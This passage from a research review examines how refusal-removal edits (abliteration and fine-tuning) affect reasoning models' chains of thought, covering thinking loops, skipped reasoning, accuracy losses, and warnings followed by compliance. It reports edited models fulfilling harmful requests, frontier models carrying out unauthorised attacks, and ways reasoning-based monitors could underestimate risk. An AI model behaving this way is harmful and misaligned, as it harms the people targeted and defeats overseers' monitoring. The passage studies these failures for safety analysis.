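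The more striking claims have the least evidence. If a model refuses none of five prompts, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 45%, and with 20 prompts it could be as high as 14%. DuoNeural's claim that larger Qwen3 models more often voice safety concerns and then comply rests on one case out of three, two out of five and four out of five. A gap as large as the one between the smallest and largest model would arise by chance nearly half the time. *Qwen3.8 27B OBLITERATED* bases its claim that the third version answers properly on 20 programming requests and 8 harder tasks. Labonne published no numbers to support the observation about Qwen3 model sizes, although the varied results on later Qwen models make it plausible.

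## What happens to the chain of thought afterwards

Removing a model's refusals can damage its reasoning in several ways. The model may never finish its chain of thought, so the user gets no answer, or it may skip the chain altogether. It may also complete the chain but answer wrongly more often than before, or warn against a request in the chain and then fulfil it. These failures have different causes, but benchmark scores alone don't show which one occurred. In ablated models, much of the apparent loss of ability is unfinished thinking, while the best evidence of skipped reasoning comes from fine-tuning.

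### Thinking loops

A thinking loop is a chain of thought that repeats itself until it reaches the token limit. Kyle Hessling recorded one when he asked a community model to plan the launch of a small web service. The model wrote the same nine-step plan 12 times, each time after a remark that it was still not being specific enough, and ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

The most detailed measurements come from Abliterlitics, an open-source project that tests edited models. Its *Gemma 4 12B Unified* (2026) compares a 12-billion-parameter reasoning model from Google with 12 edited versions published by other people. Ten are abliterations and two are LoRA add-ons made by fine-tuning. The project ran every version on the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, with chain of thought on.

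The project reports three numbers for each version. The headline score is the share of all problems that the model solved, with unanswered problems counting as wrong. The share unanswered covers problems on which the model never finished thinking. The answered-only score is accuracy on the remaining problems:

answered-only score = headline score / (1 − share unanswered)

huihui-ai's edit had a headline score of 66.9%, compared with 82.0% for the original, which looks like a serious loss of mathematical ability. But it left 24.0% of the problems unanswered, so its answered-only score was 66.9/0.76, or about 88.0%. The original left 7.6% unanswered and had an answered-only score of 88.7%. If the edited model had finished as many problems as the original, at the same 88.0% accuracy, its headline score would have been 81.3%. Most of the apparent loss is therefore unfinished thinking.

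The table shows the original model, the two fine-tuned versions and six of the ten abliterated versions. A judge model classified whether each version answered each of 400 harmful requests.

| Version | Harmful requests answered | Headline score | Unanswered | Answered-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.0% | 82.0% | 7.6% | 88.7% |
| huihui-ai | 89.8% | 66.9% | 24.0% | 88.0% |
| openyourmind | 67.0% | 53.1% | 38.2% | 86.0% |
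| obliteratus | 60.8% | 68.1% | 21.2% | 86.4% |
| jwest33 | 78.0% | 71.4% | 19.6% | 88.9% |
| trevorjs | 85.8% | 81.3% | 8.6% | 89.0% |
| coder3101 | 81.0% | 83.4% | 6.9% | 89.6% |
| Fine-tuned, general | 79.5% | 81.5% | 8.3% | 88.9% |
| Fine-tuned, cybersecurity only | 23.8% | 81.1% | 8.6% | 88.7% |

The other four abliterations left 7.7% to 8.3% unanswered. Differences of up to about 2 points from the original could easily be due to chance, so eight of the 12 edited versions looped about as often as the original. Two of those eight were abliterations that answered more than 80% of the harmful requests, so an edit can remove most refusals without causing more loops.

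The number of weights an edit changes does not reliably predict looping. huihui-ai changed only 12 of the model's 666 weight tensors (the arrays that hold its weights), while coder3101 changed 86 and had the lowest loop rate. Daily News' *Abliterlitics Benchmarks 8 Uncensored Qwen 27B Variants Across 167 GPU Hours* later compared eight edits of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the heaviest edit, which changed 841 of 850 tensors, did loop most. It stalled in 44.8% of responses.

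KL divergence at the first token is a somewhat better guide. All three Gemma edits with a divergence above 0.5 left more than 20% of problems unanswered, and none with a divergence below 0.2 left more than 9%. Between those values the results were mixed, with jwest33's edit looping often at 0.24 and coder3101's not doing so at 0.28. The limit of 0.1 in Young's study would have excluded all four edits that looped more than the original, but 12 versions of one model are too few to establish a safe threshold.

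An unfinished response can still be harmful. huihui-ai's version gave no final answer to 80 of the 400 harmful requests, but the judge, which also read the chain of thought, counted 359 responses as compliant. So at least 39 of the unfinished responses counted as compliant.

### Why answered-only scores can hide damage

A score based only on the problems a model answered leaves out those on which it got stuck, which are probably harder than average. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested unedited reasoning models on AIME competition problems. At the least random output setting, one small model looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest.

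Suppose a test has 75 easy problems and 25 hard ones. The original model solves 69 of the easy problems and 19 of the hard ones, for a score of 88%. The edited model gets stuck on every hard problem and never answers it, but solves 66 of the easy ones, so its score on the problems it answers is also 88%. But on the 75 problems that both models finish, accuracy falls from 92% to 88%. The near-equal scores for huihui-ai's edit and the original could hide a similar loss. Comparing the models only on problems that both finished would remove much of the bias.

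The headline score has the opposite weakness, because a model that needed a few more tokens is scored the same as one that could not solve the problem. Reporting all three numbers is therefore better than choosing one.

### Loops before any edit

Unedited reasoning models also loop. Pipis and colleagues counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, QwQ-32B looped in 4% of its responses, the 32-billion-parameter R1 distill in 37% and the 1.5-billion-parameter one in 76%. Looping was less common at higher temperatures, which make the choice of each token more random.

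Software can make the problem worse. Unsloth, which publishes fine-tuning tools, describes endless and repetitive output from unedited QwQ-32B and traces part of it to how one program applied a penalty meant to prevent repetition. The software developer Simon Willison found that a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, over-thought badly at its default reasoning effort. In an early attempt at the mathematics test by Abliterlitics, 92% of Gemma's responses were empty because worked examples in the prompt sent the model into loops and a rule for ending the output cut off its reasoning. An edited model's loop rate therefore means little without the original model's rate under the same settings.

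Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning. For instance, a model might be trained on examples that take a useful next step 70% of the time and return to an earlier step 30% of the time. If it can't tell which of five possible next steps is the useful one, it splits the 70% evenly among them, giving each 14%. Returning to the earlier step, at 30%, is then the most probable choice, so the model always makes it at temperature 0. Each time the model repeats a passage, it becomes more likely to repeat it again.

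Ablation could plausibly have the same effect if it blurs the activations that distinguish a useful step from the alternatives. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) offers a loose analogy from arithmetic. With selected attention heads switched off, the model sometimes kept writing text that resembled reasoning but never stated an answer. Switching off random heads more often preserved the broad structure of the reasoning, so the choice of heads mattered. The selected heads had nothing to do with refusal, so this explanation remains a hypothesis for edited models.

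### When a token limit makes an edit look better

Edits can also shorten a model's output, which can make the edited model look better under a strict token limit, as in windowsxp811203's test of Qwen3.8-27B. The project's report on Qwen3.5-27B, a copy of which is hosted by the company FriendliAI, describes a larger effect. With a limit of 256 tokens, the original model scored 34.5% on GSM8K and a version edited with Heretic scored 60.3%, an apparent gain of 26 points. But the original tended to open with long remarks about how to approach the task, and 53% of its responses ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the gain shrank to less than 8 points, from 83.9% to 91.5%.

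The project considers the remaining gain genuine, but some of it may also come from the token limit. In Featherless' *Qwen3.6 27B Uncensored HauhauCS Aggressive Safetensor Benchmark* (2026), an edit of the next Qwen version shortened the chains of thought, so more answers fitted within the limit. Adjusted for this, the edited model scored 96.6%, only 0.4 points above its original. If the original Qwen3.5-27B is nearly as good at school mathematics as that newer model, many of its errors at 2,048 tokens may still have been unfinished answers.

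Reasoning can also run out of tokens without looping. huihui-ai's edit of Qwen3.5-27B did so 30 times on harmful requests, mostly on requests for copyrighted text, where it reasoned line by line about whether its version of song lyrics was correct. A higher token limit might have let it finish some of those answers, but a model that keeps repeating one plan would only repeat it more often.

### Loops after ablation and after fine-tuning

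In the Gemma comparison, the two fine-tuned versions left 8.3% and 8.6% of problems unanswered, while the ten abliterations ranged from 6.9% to 38.2%. Fine-tuning did no better than the mildest abliterations, but it avoided the worst results. Both fine-tuned versions use add-ons trained with a method in which the model writes its own responses and a teacher model with ablated refusals corrects its next-token probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training on a model's own text tends to disturb it less, which may explain why the fine-tuned versions looped no more than the original.

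The evidence on fine-tuning is limited, because both add-ons came from one person and one of them was meant to change only cybersecurity answers. jenerallee78 also reported fewer unfinished answers from his fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B than from five other edits, but he had trained it to finish its answers. Other kinds of fine-tuning can disrupt the end of the reasoning, as happened to an OLMo model in an experiment on skipped reasoning.

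### Reasoning that the model skips

Fine-tuning can teach a reasoning model to stop reasoning, even when the training examples have nothing to do with safety. Many datasets contain questions and answers but no chains of thought. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open reasoning models on chemistry examples of this kind. The answers included explanations, but not in the separate section where a reasoning model writes its chain of thought.

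The researchers called a chain valid if it was complete, not empty and clearly separate from the final answer. The table gives the share of responses with a valid chain after fine-tuning, using each model's default format for examples without reasoning:

| Model | Chemistry | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 60% |
| 8B R1 distill (Llama) | 0% | 58% |
| Nemotron-7B | 0% | about 100% |
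| Olmo-3-7B | about 60% | 45% |

Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B improved at chemistry during the same training, reaching 50% to 57% accuracy, so someone who checked only their answers would have concluded that the fine-tuning had worked and missed the loss of reasoning.

The mathematics results suggest that skipping the chain of thought can lower accuracy. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid chain in 60% of its responses, and 98% of those responses were correct. Its overall accuracy was 80%, which implies about 53% on the responses without a valid chain. Some of the difference may be because those problems were harder, but the model could clearly still reason well when it wrote a valid chain.

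This happens partly because of how the examples represent missing reasoning. One common format includes an empty reasoning section before each answer, which teaches the model to close the section as soon as it opens. Another format omits the section entirely. Neither format preserved reasoning better in every model. The R1 distill kept valid reasoning on all its mathematics problems after training with the empty section, but on only 58% after training without it. Qwen3-8B did better when the section was omitted.

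Twist and colleagues also tried leaving the empty section out of the training loss, so that the model was not trained to write nothing there. This preserved much more reasoning in most cases. Adding chains of thought written by GPT-5-mini worked very well for Qwen3-8B and the R1 distill, but left Olmo-3-7B with valid chains on only 22% of mathematics problems. Most of Olmo's incomplete chains on these problems stopped before the model ran out of tokens, so they were not thinking loops.

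The tests used 256 questions per subject and averaged the results of two training runs. None of the training was meant to change refusals, but removing refusals with ordinary question-and-answer examples could cause the same problem. Political fine-tuning can also cause it. The Qwen model that Naseh and colleagues trained on DeepSeek's censored answers began to skip its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

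The evidence that ablation makes models skip their reasoning is much weaker. In *bad performance*, a discussion thread that gigascake opened about an abliterated 32-billion-parameter R1 distill, one user asked the model in Chinese how to reach Google from mainland China, and it answered without reasoning. But the unedited model also skipped its reasoning when the same user asked it the question in English. Cyberey and Evans had found that unedited R1 distills often do this on politically sensitive subjects, so the edit may not be the cause.

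The Heretic edit of Qwen3.5-27B is a stronger candidate. It answered 399 of 400 harmful requests and never ran out of tokens, while two other edits of the same model ran out 30 and 34 times. The project suspects that the edit suppressed long thinking. But it may have shortened the reasoning without removing it, and the original model's result can't serve as a baseline because that model refused almost every request. Ablation doesn't use examples that teach a model to leave its reasoning empty, so if it does cause models to skip reasoning, it must do so in some other way.

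### Complete reasoning with less accurate answers

Some edits reduce ability, and loops can't explain all of the loss. Abliterlitics ran the Gemma versions on several multiple-choice tests without letting them reason first, and scored them from the probabilities they gave to the options. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, the original scored 50.0%. The score fell by 22.4 points in openyourmind's version, 10.8 in obliteratus's and 5.6 in huihui-ai's. None of these versions lost more than 3 points in mathematics when only answered questions were counted. Writing out the steps may have compensated for some of the damage, or school mathematics may have been too easy to reveal it.

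All 12 edited versions also scored lower than the original, by 1.6 to 17.2 points, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A truthful answer on that test often rejects the question's premise, which resembles refusing, so an edit meant to reduce refusals might affect both. The project's Qwen reports show similar losses. According to Techyon's *Abliteration Forensics on Qwen3.6-27B*, one of five edits of that model lost 10.6 points, though its publisher had claimed enhanced capabilities.

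A low rate of unfinished answers doesn't mean the reasoning is sound. According to FriendliAI's copy of the project's results, huihui-ai's edit of a smaller Qwen3.5 model had the fewest cut-off responses of the three edits tested, at 2.2%, but was also the most damaged, keeping only 92.7% of the original's score on GSM8K and 86.1% on a science test. The project attributes the low cut-off rate to the edit's degraded reasoning being shorter. In FriendliAI's copy of the results for the 9-billion-parameter version, huihui-ai's edit lowered the GSM8K score from 87.6% to 82.0% and the general knowledge score by 1.5 points.

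School mathematics tests may also miss damage that matters in longer reasoning. Suppose an edit lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99.5%, and the model never corrects a mistake. The chance of completing ten steps correctly falls only from 99% to 95%, but for 200 steps it falls from 82% to 37%. Real models catch some of their errors, so the actual effect would be smaller, but it could help explain why Yamaguchi and colleagues found typical losses of 5% to 30% on harder reasoning tests.

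These scores don't show whether the faulty reasoning looks convincing. In the thread about the abliterated R1 distill, a user asked which is larger, 9.11 or 9.8. The unedited model was right both times and the edited one wrong both times, but two attempts at one question are very little evidence. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) provides better evidence of a change in style. It tested models from two families on decisions that contained nothing to refuse, and the unedited versions refused none of 10,800. After abliteration, the models justified their decisions at greater length and used fewer words of uncertainty, though their stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. Users may find longer and less hesitant explanations more persuasive, whether or not the answers are right.

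Fine-tuning is not consistently better or worse than ablation for accuracy. The two fine-tuned Gemma versions lost less than 2 points on each of the project's main tests except TruthfulQA, and so did three of the abliterated versions. The safety tax can be far larger when developers fine-tune a model on unfamiliar text. Fine-tuning also doesn't necessarily make the remaining reasoning worse. In a small check with a model judge, Twist and colleagues found that the valid chains that remained after their training were about as correct as before.

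### Warnings followed by compliance

An edited model may write that a request is dangerous and then fulfil it. DuoNeural reports this in its abliterated Qwen3 models and claims that it is more common in larger models, but the claim is based on only 13 prompts across three models. The 95% confidence intervals for the rate run from about 6% to 79% for the smallest model and 38% to 96% for the largest, so a true rate of 50% in all three would fit the results.

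The edit may not have caused the mismatches either, since the two larger models complied just as often before it. DuoNeural attributes the mismatches to abliteration disabling the refusal in the answer but leaving the safety reasoning intact. If so, the unedited models should have refused more often than the edited ones.

One of the reported cases isn't clearly a contradiction between the chain of thought and the answer. In DuoNeural's printed example from the 8-billion-parameter model, the chain of thought includes a statement that a hacking technique may be illegal and a plan to make sure the user understands the risks. The model then complies with the harmful request and adds caveats, as its reasoning had proposed. It would be a contradiction if the reasoning concluded that the model must refuse and the model then complied.

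A useful count would separate these cases, and the labelling scheme in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) could help. The scheme gives a judge model the request and the reasoning but not the final answer. The judge records if the reasoning considers whether the model is allowed to answer, and which pretext it gives for answering, such as treating the request as fiction or planning to add a disclaimer. Without the answer, the judge can't infer a justification from the fact that the model complied.

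Mismatches also occur in models that have not been ablated. The reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested often described a request as harmful before complying. Unedited frontier models do something similar. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined runs in which several such models carried out unauthorised attacks. In their reasoning, the models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of those runs, depending on the model, often while also stating that the targets were simulated. No experiment has compared ablation and fine-tuning on the same model to see which produces more mismatches.

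### Reading the reasoning as evidence of motives

Experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues showed that the chain of thought influences the answer, so it is not merely an explanation added after the answer is settled. But a warning followed by compliance doesn't necessarily mean that the model was going to refuse and the edit overrode the refusal.

But a warning in the chain of thought is better evidence that the model recognised a danger than that it was inclined to refuse, because harmfulness and refusal correspond to partly separate directions in the activations. Reasoning that excuses a request can also come before either a harmful answer or a safe one. After Yong and Bach's safety training, the model sometimes still excused a request in its reasoning and then answered safely.

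The reasons that a model gives for complying are equally uncertain. In s1.1-7B, the activations favoured compliance before the model wrote any excuse, so an excuse such as assuming that the user is a security professional may contribute to compliance without being its original cause. In many of the attacks by frontier models, the reasoning never mentioned harm, so a lack of warnings or excuses doesn't show that an action is harmless.

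This matters for anyone who monitors models by reading their reasoning. A monitor calibrated on an unedited model might use explicit warnings to predict refusals. After ablation, the same warnings could precede compliance, and the monitor would underestimate the risk. The less hesitant style reported in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* is another reason to recalibrate a monitor after an edit, even for tasks unrelated to safety.

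To test whether a particular warning in the chain of thought affects the answer, researchers could keep the chain of thought fixed and sample many answers, then delete the warning and sample again. If the model complies nine times out of ten in both cases, the warning made little difference. If compliance rises from five times out of ten to nine, the warning was reducing it. DuoNeural's counts can't establish whether an edit weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing, but running this test on the model before and after the edit would.
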